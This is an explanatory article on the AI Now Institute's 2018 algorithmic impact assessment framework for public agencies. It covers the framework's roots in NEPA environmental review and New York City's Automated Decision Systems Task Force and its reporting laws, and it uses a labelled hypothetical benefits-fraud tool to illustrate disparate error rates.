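# The AI Now Institute's 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessment Framework for Public Agencies

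## What was the 2018 framework for, and what did it take from environmental review?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured account of what an automated decision system may do to people. An agency prepares it before using the system and renews it during use. The AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, published a framework for such assessments on 9 April 2018. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote it for public agencies such as police departments, courts and school districts. They borrowed the main idea from US environmental law, under which a federal agency must study the effects of a major project before approving it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) proposes that an agency evaluate its own system, disclose it, take public comments and let outside researchers examine it. If the assessment fell short, the agency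 would face a challenge before an oversight body or a court.

Crawford and Whittaker had founded the AI Now Institute less than five months earlier, in November 2017, following a 2016 symposium organised by the White House science office. They wanted researchers to treat the use of AI in courts, schools and hospitals as a social problem before a technical one. In its 2017 report, AI Now had called on core public agencies to stop using unaudited "black box" systems. Agencies needed a procedure for examining systems to meet that demand, and the 2018 framework offered one.

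### The systems and the problem

An automated decision system is software that makes or helps make decisions about people, together with the data and human practices around it. Reisman and colleagues wanted each agency to publish its own definition and did not set a single legal one. They gave examples of where the boundary might lie. A criminal justice agency's definition would cover statistical tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A school authority's would cover models that rate individual teachers, such as the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which many US jurisdictions used. A word processor's spell-checker would not count, even if an official used it on the notes of an important meeting.

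Predictive policing makes the definition harder to draft. Some of these tools forecast crime by place without profiling individuals, so a definition that covers only individual profiling, like the one in EU data protection law, would miss them. They can still have a disparate impact, meaning a markedly worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. AI Now also insisted that a "system" is more than its code, because a risk score's effect on a defendant depends partly on how police officers and judges supply its inputs and read its outputs.

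In 2018 few agencies had to disclose the automated decision systems they used. The public relied on journalists, researchers and public records requests, with uneven results. Students at the University of Maryland requested records on criminal risk assessment in all fifty states. The replies varied so much that they were hard to compare, and the students sometimes had to explain to officials what a criminal justice algorithm was. In New Orleans the data analysis company Palantir had given the police its platform for free, so the arrangement largely escaped the city council's notice. The mayor's office let the contract lapse in March 2018, after a reporter revealed it.

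Against this background Reisman and colleagues gave the framework four policy goals:

- to respect the public's right to know which systems affect their lives, by listing and describing them;
- to build up agencies' own expertise, so that they can foresee problems such as disparate impact or a loss of due process;
- to make agencies more accountable by giving outside researchers a continuing opportunity to audit the systems;
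- to let the public respond to the use of a system and, if necessary, dispute it.

### How an environmental impact statement works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires the responsible agency to write an environmental impact statement (EIS) for each major federal action that significantly affects the environment. An EIS is a public document that describes the effects of the proposed action and its alternatives. The Uinta Basin Railway, an 88-mile line meant to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah, illustrates the review process. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted most of that railway's review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

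1. In scoping, the agency announces that it will prepare a statement and settles which effects and alternatives to study.
2. The agency writes a draft. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, issued its draft in October 2020.
3. The public comments. The Board held six meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments.
4. The agency publishes a final statement. The Board's appeared in August 2021 and ran to more than 3,600 pages.
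5. The agency decides. In December 2021 the Board approved the line, because it judged that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the environmental harm.
6. Opponents may go to court. A Colorado county and several environmental groups did so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court cancelled both the statement and the approval. It held that the Board should have looked harder at the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

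NEPA requires an agency to study and disclose harm, but not to avoid it. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The case concerned a planned ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department feared that the development could eliminate more than half of the valley's mule deer, which numbered over 30,000. The Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15 percent and summarised the state's contrary view in its EIS. An appeals court had read NEPA as requiring action against the harm. The Supreme Court ruled that the Forest Service had to discuss possible measures in reasonable detail but did not have to adopt them. Once it had followed the procedure, it could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost.

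The Court did think that the duty to gather and publish information was "almost certain" to affect what an agency decides, because officials would learn of the harm before committing resources and outsiders would learn of it too.

Reisman and colleagues made a similar and fairly modest claim. They wrote that environmental review had by no means solved environmental degradation, but had a reputation for making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and for informing the public about complex science. Their support for this was thin, consisting of a sentence from a 2008 law review article on privacy decisions in government, which reported that many people inside and outside agencies considered NEPA a success in this respect. They also gave a counterexample, in which residents of a historically Black neighbourhood in Corpus Christi, Texas, won a multi-million-dollar settlement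 against the Federal Highway Administration after the environmental assessment for a highway had failed to predict that the road would segregate them further.

### What AI Now took, added and left out

In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst had already proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on environmental impact statements, before adopting predictive policing tools. Departments would use them to compare the likely discriminatory effects of their options. Reisman and colleagues presented their framework as a complement to his and extended the idea from policing to public agencies in general. They also drew on privacy and human rights impact assessments.

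Reisman and colleagues took public comment from the environmental impact statement (EIS), along with the rule that an assessment must come before the agency commits itself. They left out the comparison of the proposed action with alternatives, which is a required and central part of an EIS. They asked an agency to explain why a system would have a net positive effect on the communities concerned, but not to compare it with a different product or with using no software.

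AI Now went beyond NEPA in arguing that the public should be able to stop an agency from using a system that fails to benefit the people it affects. Under NEPA, no court could stop the ski resort on those grounds. The nearest precedent AI Now cited was a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, which requires elected supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before it is used. The 2018 framework therefore combines a duty to disclose with something close to a veto, but NEPA is a precedent only for the duty to disclose.

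Reisman and colleagues also compared their proposal with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, a month after their report. The DPIA requirement covers companies as well as public bodies, and an organisation that finds a high risk may have to consult its data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share these assessments with the public, and that the process has no built-in review by outside researchers and no due process for individuals. This is a fair description of the DPIA by itself, but it leaves out the individual rights elsewhere in the GDPR. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) recounts how ride-hailing drivers later used those rights in court to make Uber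 and its competitor Ola disclose data about their pay, work assignments and suspensions.

### Does the analogy hold?

Metcalf and colleagues interpret the analogy differently. In their reading, who could make demands on whom mattered more in NEPA than what the documents contained. They describe three parties: an actor that builds or runs something, a forum (usually a regulator) that judges it, and a public that can make the forum do its job. Someone who opposes a mine or a pipeline usually has little standing to sue the company, because courts require proof of a direct material injury. Under NEPA, the opponent can instead sue the agency that accepted the assessment, arguing that the assessment ignored an effect, measured it badly, or should have led to a less harmful design.

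The main example is environmental justice, the question of whether polluting projects end up in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Early impact statements paid it little attention. Communities sued over this, public concern grew, and the president eventually ordered agencies to consider it. The communities did not win every case, but their lawsuits gradually widened the range of harms that agencies had to study.

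If this is right, an AIA that an agency writes and files away will achieve little, however good its questions are. But people harmed by software may not be able to sue in the same way. US federal courts require an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent, and in 2016 the Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" is not enough. Robert Williams, whom the Detroit police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match, could sue because the arrest had injured him personally. Other residents whom the same system might misidentify have no comparable claim. Metcalf and colleagues hope that an assessment law would create procedural rights that courts accept, but the 2016 ruling gives some reason to doubt that federal courts would accept them. Their argument also rests on the history of one statute and a handful of lawsuits, and they do not compare review systems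 that give people access to courts with those that do not.

### The model since 2025

On 29 May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in the Uinta Basin case. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what an EIS covers and in how much detail, so long as the agency's choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. The Board did not have to study oil wells and refineries, because these were separate projects outside its authority. Even if an EIS is defective, a court need not overturn the project's approval unless there is reason to think that a fuller one might have changed the agency's decision. The other three justices agreed with the outcome on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal power to refuse a railway because of what others would do with its cargo.

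Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed the law. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified, modified or replaced the standard of review. Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus, quoted in WBHM's *Supreme Court limits environmental reviews of infrastructure projects*, called the ruling a "major cutback" and said that the bar on considering upstream and downstream effects had not been the law for fifty years. Supporters also saw a large change. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcomed the end of an era in which some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a tool for blocking infrastructure.

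The ruling weakens the argument of Metcalf and colleagues, because opponents can still sue but can win less, so an agency has less reason to fear them. The part about separate projects would fit software poorly. Reisman and colleagues wanted an assessment of a risk score to cover what judges do with it. If a court applied the railway reasoning to an AIA law, it might let the agency that buys the score leave out the judges' use of it, because the agency has no authority over judges.

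The second change concerns public comment, which NEPA's own text barely covers. The duties to circulate a draft, invite comments and answer opposing views came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, issued in 1978 on President Carter's instructions. President Trump revoked those instructions in January 2025. The council then withdrew the regulations, effective 11 April 2025, saying it probably had no power to bind other agencies without a presidential order. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. The council had received about 108,000 submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. This shows that an agency can take comments and proceed as before, although the council treated the matter as a question of legal authority,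 on which the number of letters has little bearing.

By July 2025 at least four agencies had rewritten their own procedures in ways that would narrow the analysis and cut back public comment, as Stevenson reported in *Interior's NEPA changes largely cut public out of permitting process* (2025). The Interior Department, which manages much of the federal government's land, moved most of its rules into an internal handbook. Huffman, Ansari and Leger Fernandez (2025), three House Democrats, protested that the department no longer had to publish a draft EIS or respond meaningfully to comments. According to figures they cited, public comment had led to changes in 62 percent of the reviews assessed. The figures come from opponents of the change, but they are more specific than any evidence Reisman and colleagues had in 2018. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has sued over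 the new procedures.

The public can still comment. Amendments that Congress passed in 2023 require an agency to invite comments when it announces that it will prepare an EIS, as the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) acknowledged. Interior would also keep seeking comments on impact statements for large projects, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior trims environmental reviews to speed project development*. But people have much less to comment on at the announcement than they do with a draft, because the agency has not yet written down what it expects to happen.

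These changes apply only to federal agencies under NEPA, so a city or state that wants algorithmic impact assessments can still copy NEPA as it stood in 2018. It would be wise to write the draft, the comment period, the duty to reply to comments and the standard of court review into the law itself, because these are the parts of NEPA that were weakened.

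## How would an agency carry out an assessment, step by step?

An agency following the 2018 framework first writes four documents: a definition of "automated decision system", a disclosure of each system it has or wants, a self-assessment, and a plan for giving outside researchers access. The next steps are public comment, a possible challenge and regular renewal. Reisman and colleagues let agencies publish the documents together or one at a time in that order, but always before the decision to use the system is final.

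The AI Now Institute suggested fitting the assessment into an agency's existing purchasing process. In New York City, which it used as a model, an agency identifies a need, invites bids, selects a vendor, negotiates a contract and registers it with the city comptroller. The agency should finish the assessment before it signs the contract, while it can still change the terms or cancel the purchase.

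Some systems never go through purchasing. Seattle police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant, police in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance technology with money from local police foundations, and Palantir provided its platform in New Orleans for free. Reisman and colleagues therefore applied the assessment requirement to every system, however an agency acquires it. They argued that an assessment would have led to closer review of the New Orleans platform and might have led the city to reject it. That is plausible, but the responsibility for announcing the platform would have fallen to the police department, which had kept the partnership secret.

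In a hypothetical example, a county benefits office wants software that scores claims for likely fraud. If the software flagged a claimant, the office would suspend payments until a caseworker had investigated. The county has 10,000 claimants, 8,000 in one ethnic group and 2,000 in another.

### Defining the systems

Reisman and colleagues suggested a definition for teacher evaluation that covers the "systems, tools, or statistical models" used to rate teachers. The benefits office could adapt this to cover tools that estimate an individual claimant's risk of fraud, which would include the new software but not a spell-checker. An agency may borrow a definition that has survived a court challenge elsewhere, and may reuse its own for later systems. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems must publish a definition, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable.

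Each agency writes the definition that decides its own duties, so it could avoid some of them by writing a narrow one. If the benefits office covered only software that acts without human involvement, it could argue that the fraud tool falls outside the definition because a caseworker investigates every flag, and disclose nothing. Reisman and colleagues proposed that people could object during the comment period and bring a challenge if an agency left out a system that it should reasonably have counted.

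These answers work when the definition's wording is plainly too narrow, but they do little about a system that nobody outside the agency has heard of, as in New Orleans. An oversight body could help if it had the power to inspect an agency's software and correct the definition, but Reisman and colleagues did not give it that power. A legislature could also write the definition itself, although agreeing on one is hard, as New York City's task force later found.

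### Disclosure and trade secrets

The agency publishes each system's purpose and reach, the internal rules for using it, and the timetable for introducing it. The benefits office could do this on one page, stating that the tool selects claims for investigation, that it scores all 10,000 claimants, that the office suspends payments to anyone flagged, and that the tool will come into use in January.

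Reisman and colleagues thought even such a short notice would be useful. They pointed to Seattle, where an ordinance requires the city to disclose its surveillance technology. By mid-March 2018, city agencies had not started the required reports on equipment already in use, but the city had begun to publish a simple list of that equipment. With such a list, journalists and researchers can request records about a named system instead of guessing what an agency calls its software.

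Vendors may claim that the details are trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues accepted that parts of a product have commercial value, but doubted that its existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment do. At a minimum, they wanted contracts to require vendors to waive secrecy over testing, validation and disparate impact. Without a waiver, the benefits office might know how often the fraud tool is wrong about each group but be unable to publish the figures.

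AI Now expected vendors that welcomed scrutiny to gain a competitive advantage. That depends on there being competition, because an agency with only one possible supplier, or with the offer of a free product, has less power to insist on a waiver.

### Self-assessment

The agency would then evaluate the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to decide in advance which issues to examine, so that readers could compare one assessment with another. Each assessment would contain enough detail for outside experts and a plain summary for everyone else. The agency would also consult affected communities before the formal comment period. It would explain how people could appeal and how it would correct errors.

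AI Now asked agencies to consider two kinds of harm. Allocative harm means denying people resources or opportunities, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a particular zip code. Representational harm means reinforcing the subordination of a group. AI Now's example was Google's photo service, which labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas". If a system that flags possible benefit fraud causes a claimant to lose benefits wrongly, the harm is allocative. If its flags lead staff to treat everyone in one group as a likely cheat, the harm is representational, and counting the system's errors will not reveal it.

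Suppose the vendor tests the fraud tool on the county's past claims and gets these invented results:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All claimants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 240 | 640 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 5% | 12% | 6.4% |

Publishing only the overall rate of 6.4% would hide the gap between the groups. The tool wrongly flagged 240 people in the smaller group, but would have wrongly flagged only 100 at the larger group's rate. The smaller group makes up 20% of claimants but 37.5% of those wrongly flagged. A good self-assessment would publish both groups' rates, try to explain the difference and propose a remedy, such as having a caseworker check each flag before the office suspends any payment.

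The office could also choose a measure that shows no gap. Suppose the tool correctly flags another 400 people in the larger group and 240 in the smaller one. Half the flags in each group are then correct, and the office could truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable for both. Reisman and colleagues did not say which figure an agency must publish.

The objection in Metcalf, Moss and colleagues' *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) centres on this freedom. They argue that an "impact" is a measurable stand-in for a harm, and that whoever runs the assessment has a large say in choosing it. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from Data & Society, the research institute where several of them worked, gives the example of a hiring algorithm. Unequal error rates for men and women are the impact, and unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. For the fraud tool,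 the 12% error rate is an impact, while the harm might be an eviction after a month without benefits. How often that happens depends on how long investigations take, which a test of the software cannot show.

A system can also hurt people when it works exactly as designed, which Data & Society describes as a "specification dilemma". For example, accurate facial recognition can discourage people from joining a protest. Similarly, a fraud tool that never made a mistake might frighten eligible people out of claiming.

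A measure can be far from the harm it is meant to capture. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a child welfare tool to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The tool predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, point out that neither outcome is abuse. Both reflect what neighbours and officials do, including any bias in whom they report. A fraud tool trained on past investigations would have a similar problem, because some of its "correct" flags might reflect only whom the office had investigated most closely.

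An agency cannot easily ensure that it has found all the harms by assessing more thoroughly, because it would need another assessment to check the first, and so on. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". Their remedy is an outside forum that can order changes to the system. Technical experts, social scientists and affected communities would agree on which harms to measure, and the communities would be paid for their work. Data & Society also wants a broad range of participants to design the process by consensus and keep its measures close to actual harms.

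The 2018 framework includes early consultation and public comment, but the agency makes the final choice of measures. Requiring consensus would correct that, but a benefits office and the people it investigates may never agree on what counts as a harm, and someone would still have to decide.

### Access for outside researchers

In the fourth document, the agency explains how outside experts will examine the system, starting within about six months of its introduction and continuing while it is in use. Reisman and colleagues did not think affected people should have to do this themselves, since few have the time or training. A single case may also reveal little. For example, an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have shown that more than 80% of people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men.

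For many systems, AI Now expected researchers to need inputs, outputs and basic information about the algorithm, but not its source code. Agencies would often have to supply training data or records of past decisions. In the fraud example, researchers could compare the flags with the investigation results to see whether the rates of 5% and 12% hold in practice. Assessments made before a system is in use must rely on tests and earlier cases, as the conference poster *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes, while later ones can trace actual consequences.

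The agency would keep a public log of who received access and why. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trust and help choose the questions. Researchers would publish their findings openly, after a delay if necessary, and submit them to peer review.

Some evidence suggests that outside testing can change products. Metcalf and colleagues cite the Gender Shades project, led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial facial analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the systems the project had tested than in comparable systems it had not tested. The researchers had no privileged access and no power to order changes, so the pressure probably came from publicity. A benefits office may face less pressure because its claimants cannot go to a competitor.

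Six months is also a long time for someone whose payments have stopped. Under the framework, researchers could ask for an earlier review during the comment period if the self-assessment was inadequate, but the agency did not have to agree.

The AI Now Institute warned that external auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, who would do the agency's monitoring without pay. Auditors inside the agency would have conflicts of interest. The institute proposed that legislation fund an independent, government-wide oversight body, similar to an inspector general's office, to support research and community involvement. Legislation could also pay external auditors directly and support community boards that review research proposals. All of these remedies depend on a legislature providing the money.

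### Comments and challenges

An agency can hold one comment period for all four documents or a separate one for each. Reisman and colleagues saw some advantage in settling the definition and the list of systems first. In the fraud case, commenters could ask why the tool makes more mistakes about the smaller group, how long suspensions last, and whether the training data came from investigations that focused on certain neighbourhoods. A legal aid group could ask for an outside review before January.

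Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, doubts that one round of comments is enough. It does not let the two sides work through a problem together, and community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to take part. The early consultation in the 2018 framework might help with the first problem. Community groups would need paid expert help to address the second.

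If the agency does not fix a problem after the comment period, people can take it to an oversight body or a court. Reisman and colleagues included this step because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. Challengers could argue that the agency had ignored the requirements, or that its self-assessment had missed or failed to address a serious concern. They might obtain an order requiring the agency to publish the error rates for each group, or to reject a vendor's excessive claim of secrecy.

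They might also stop the tool altogether, but Reisman and colleagues gave no test for when a system fails to benefit the people it affects. The fraud tool might save money that the county then spends on other claimants, while 240 people in the smaller group wrongly lose their payments. An oversight body would have to weigh the savings against those wrongful losses without guidance.

Selbst also expects institutions to reshape assessments to fit their own routines. He writes mainly about companies, which tend to treat legal duties as questions of profit and liability, but he notes that public agencies similarly reinterpret policies to suit their main mission. A benefits office under orders to reduce fraud might come to see wrongly flagging claimants as a normal part of its work.

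Courts may not correct this. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating diversity offices and training programmes, which judges came to accept as evidence of compliance even where they had achieved little. A judge might accept a long, tidy assessment of the fraud tool in the same way.

He proposes that the law set concrete minimum standards for results and specify which harms count. For example, a law could forbid a tool that wrongly flags one group more than 1.5 times as often as another. The fraud tool would fail that standard no matter how well the office had completed its paperwork.

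A standard like this needs careful drafting, because the office could meet it by making the tool worse for the larger group. If the share of that group wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 8%, the ratio would fall to exactly 1.5, but the total number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 640 to 880. Metcalf and colleagues oppose leaving the list of impacts to a regulator, because regulators know too little about how people experience a system. The two remedies can be combined, since Selbst wants the law to set only a minimum and would leave the rest to a more cooperative process. Claimants could help draft the minimum, and they would have good reason to insist that it limit the total as well as the ratio.

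Selbst has more confidence in the written record than in early prevention. Even a reluctant assessment can document why an organisation made its choices, and lawmakers can learn from that later. The record can also help in a discrimination case against an employer, which may depend on whether a less discriminatory model was available. That is hard to prove if nobody wrote down the options. The 2018 framework would provide only part of this record, because it does not require agencies to compare alternatives.

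### Renewal and open questions

Reisman and colleagues suggested that agencies renew each assessment regularly, for example every two years, with new opportunities to comment and bring a challenge. If the system, its setting and the need for research access had not changed significantly, the agency could limit the renewal to minor updates. This saves work, but changes outside the software are easy to miss. If the smaller group in the county grew from 2,000 claimants to 4,000 and the error rate stayed at 12%, the tool would wrongly flag 480 of them instead of 240, even though its code had not changed.

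The framework sets no length for the comment period, so an agency could allow a week or three months. It does not identify the oversight body that would hear challenges, specify whether an agency may use a system while a challenge is pending, or include a penalty for an agency that publishes nothing. Reisman and colleagues wrote for many kinds of agency and left these choices to each jurisdiction. A legislature adopting the framework would have to add a deadline, a body to decide challenges and a penalty, because a challenge has little force without them.

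The framework also does not rank systems by risk. Once a system falls within the definition, the agency must complete every step, whether the software assigns parking permits or suspends benefits. An agency with many minor systems therefore has a reason to write a narrow definition, since it has no other way to reduce the work. Selbst suggests that a developer could complete a brief assessment if its design resembles one that has already passed a full assessment, modelled on the shorter reviews that NEPA allows for some projects. Public agencies would also need to check the system against the local population, because a fraud tool that works well in one county may make many more mistakes in another.

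## What did New York City do with the proposal?

New York City did not adopt the 2018 framework. It set up an advisory group, the Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which included one of the framework's four authors. In November 2019 the Task Force recommended a much weaker form of assessment. Since then the city has required its agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. In November 2025 the City Council voted to create an office that would assess tools before agencies use them, but by the end of August 2026 the city had not announced that the office was open.

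### From source code to a task force

The law behind the Task Force is older than the framework. On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city, and let the public test those systems. Vacca said he had been unable to answer constituents who asked about the results of such software. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) traces what happened to his bill. AI Now and its allies published this shadow report in December 2019, and Rashida Richardson of AI Now edited it.

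At a hearing in October 2017, city officials doubted that they could implement the bill. They also warned that it could make the city's computers less secure and help people game the systems. Most public comments supported the bill. One draft from that autumn would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system agencies used, with the purpose of each. The mayor would also have had to publish a plan for releasing technical information, or explain what prevented it. The draft also proposed a task force.

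The 7 December version of the bill removed every disclosure duty and kept only the task force. The council passed it 47 to 0 four days later. Mayor Bill de Blasio returned it on 17 January 2018 without signing or vetoing it, according to the certificate attached to the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 49 of 2018* (2018).

Losing the list probably did more damage than losing the source code. Reisman and colleagues expected that outside researchers could often examine a system without its code, but nobody can examine a system without knowing it exists.

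Local Law 49 gave the Task Force 18 months to make recommendations on six matters:

- which systems its proposed procedures should cover;
- how people could get an explanation of a decision;
- how to find out whether a system affects protected groups disproportionately;
- what to do when such a system harms someone;
- what information to publish;
- whether the city could archive systems and their data.

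The law did not require the city to follow the advice. It gave members no power to demand records and let the chair exclude members from meetings that might involve confidential information.

### AI Now's part in the Task Force

De Blasio announced the Task Force on 16 May 2018, five weeks after AI Now published its framework. Its members included Meredith Whittaker, whom a coalition of advocates and researchers had recommended, among others, in a letter to the mayor that January. The Task Force's final report lists her among the members who contributed (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

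The Task Force had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers. Nine of the 20, including all three co-chairs, worked for the city. Outsiders had a small majority, but the group recommended only what it could agree on, so a few members on either side could block a proposal.

AI Now also submitted comments to the Task Force's public forums, which gave its ideas a second clear route into the discussion. However, the Task Force's final report does not cite the 2018 framework or credit any recommendation to Whittaker or AI Now. Similarities between the two documents alone do not show that the framework influenced the report.

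### Eighteen months without a list

The Task Force spent its first months debating the definition of "automated decision system" and never agreed on one. Local Law 49 covered any computerised algorithm used to "make or assist in making decisions". Read literally, this could include a spreadsheet sum that an employee acts on. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad to avoid leaving out important systems. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the law was meant to address and make the recommendations impossible to carry out.

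On 4 April 2019 the council's technology committee questioned the co-chairs, who admitted that the Task Force still had no definition and had not reviewed a single New York City system. The chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the public or the members. Members from outside government had repeatedly asked for examples. Two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the technology researcher Solon Barocas, testified together at the hearing.

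City officials were cautious because they could not easily say which tools fell under the law, and because they worried about privacy, security and vendors' proprietary information. Both problems were real, but neither explains why members saw no examples for almost a year. A week after the hearing, AI Now published a chart of known New York systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart was incomplete, but AI Now made it without an agreed definition. The city later worked out a legal review procedure, which it could have done at the start, and members used it to examine four examples from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

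Richardson also criticised how the Task Force dealt with the public. Its website appeared in November 2018 but did not name all the members until February 2019. The first public forum took place in April 2019, and the chairs ended it 30 minutes early after audience members asked critical questions. The Task Force did not advertise the later community meetings on its website. The Queens meeting was advertised only in notices at the host library and on a council member's Twitter account.

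The Task Force gave a more favourable account of its work. It reported holding two forums and six community sessions across the five boroughs, and collecting more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. It acknowledged that the communities it most wanted to reach often had more urgent concerns, and found that people were more interested in discussing policy areas that affected them. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, for example, came to a forum because their landlord planned to install facial recognition at the entrance. This experience supports AI Now's idea of inviting comments on one named system at a time.

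### What the Task Force recommended

De Blasio released the report on 19 November 2019. It proposed a central office, which it called an "Organizational Structure", to write guidelines and advise agencies. The table compares the report's recommendations with the steps of the 2018 framework.

| 2018 framework | Task Force report |
|---|---|
| Each agency publishes its own definition | No new definition; the central office writes guidelines for ranking systems by priority |
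| The agency discloses each system before deciding to use it | Agencies report on the highest-priority systems first; the city publishes the reports after a legal and security review |
| The agency assesses errors, bias and harm before use | Agencies check selected high-priority systems for disproportionate impact |
| The public comments before the agency acquires a system | The public comments on the central guidelines; agencies consult communities about particular systems where practical |
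| Outside researchers have continuing access | Agencies may ask outside experts to carry out parts of an assessment |
| People can challenge a poor assessment or a harmful system | People use existing complaint and appeal channels and a new online portal |
| The agency renews the assessment, for example every two years | No fixed interval |

The Task Force improved on the framework in two respects. It ranked systems by priority, which would spare agencies a full review of minor tools. The ranking would take account of a system's possible effect on people's liberty or finances, how long that effect would last, and whether staff could explain how the system worked. The Task Force also specified that a check for disproportionate impact must at least measure differences between groups in outcomes and errors. In the earlier example of the county benefits office, this check would show that the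 fraud tool flags 24% of the smaller group and 10% of the larger one, and wrongly flags 12% and 5%, respectively.

The parts that gave outsiders influence mostly disappeared. An agency would consult communities while developing or buying a system only if this did not conflict with "the efficient operation of government". Otherwise, it could ask for their views once the system was running. During an assessment, it would take outside input where "legally permissible and operationally feasible". The agency would normally judge what was feasible, so an agency that wanted to avoid criticism could easily find a reason not to take outside input.

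Researchers would have no right of access, because the agency would choose whether to invite them. The right to challenge would also be narrower. A claimant could dispute the suspension of her own benefits, but a legal aid group could not contest an assessment that had overlooked the tool's higher error rate for her demographic group. Some members wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the Task Force left them out. If an assessment found an unjustified impact, officials would meet and draw up an action plan, but nobody could order the agency to stop using the system.

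### The shadow report's alternative

AI Now and its allies wrote the shadow report before seeing the city's report, so it does not respond to the final recommendations. It is also an account of their own campaign, but the city's report confirms its main points about the missing definition, the late examples and the disagreements among members. Richardson wrote in the shadow report that agencies had given selective information about only one system, whereas the Task Force counted four. She relied on articles from April and September 2019, so members may have seen the other three later.

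The shadow report recommended that agencies carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before acquiring or developing a system, and cited the 2018 framework as its source. Each agency would assess its own systems, invite comments, respond to them and then publish the final assessment. Outside researchers would have access to archived data.

The coalition proposed a definition covering any software or process that aims to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making", which is at least as broad as the wording that had troubled the Task Force. But agencies could exclude whole categories, such as short-lived spreadsheet formulas that do not inform significant policy decisions, if they published the exclusion with a reason. The public could then challenge it. Allowing exclusions is a practical way to handle spreadsheets because it avoids a long argument over borderline cases before anyone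 has looked at the obvious ones.

Several recommendations filled gaps in the framework:

- The city would require agencies to adopt a standard for disproportionate impact. One example was a four-fifths test, similar to the one used in US employment law. An agency whose system failed the test would have to explain publicly why it needed the system and show that no less discriminatory alternative existed.
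- An agency would answer a request for an explanation within 20 days, or within five business days in critical matters such as public benefits.
- It would stop using a harmful system at once if it had a comparable manual process. If stopping would do more harm, it would redesign the system with the people affected.
- A permanent independent body would enforce the rules.
- People could sue if an agency's system had injured them.

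The fraud tool would fail a four-fifths test because it flags 10% of the larger group, which is well under four-fifths of the 24% it flags in the smaller group. The requirement to show that no better alternative exists also restores a part of environmental review that Reisman and colleagues left out when they borrowed from it. However, the right to sue is narrower than a NEPA challenge. It would help someone whose benefits the county had wrongly stopped, but not a resident who objected to the assessment before anyone was hurt.

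Richardson also concluded that task forces in other governments need the authority to obtain information about existing systems, and money to pay independent experts and members who are not civil servants. New York's Task Force had no such authority, and its members were unpaid.

### Annual lists of tools

On the day he released the Task Force's report, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer by executive order. The post was the closest equivalent to the central office that the Task Force had proposed. It lasted until 2022, when the new mayor, Eric Adams, reorganised the city's technology agencies. The Office of Technology and Innovation now manages the reporting of algorithmic tools.

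A law requiring agencies to report their tools took longer to pass. Council member Peter Koo, who had led the April 2019 hearing, introduced the bill on 26 November 2019, a week after the Task Force's report and shortly before the shadow report. The council passed it on 15 December 2021. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022) records that the mayor returned it unsigned on 14 January 2022, which explains the year in its official title. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026) calls the law "Local Law 35 of 2021".

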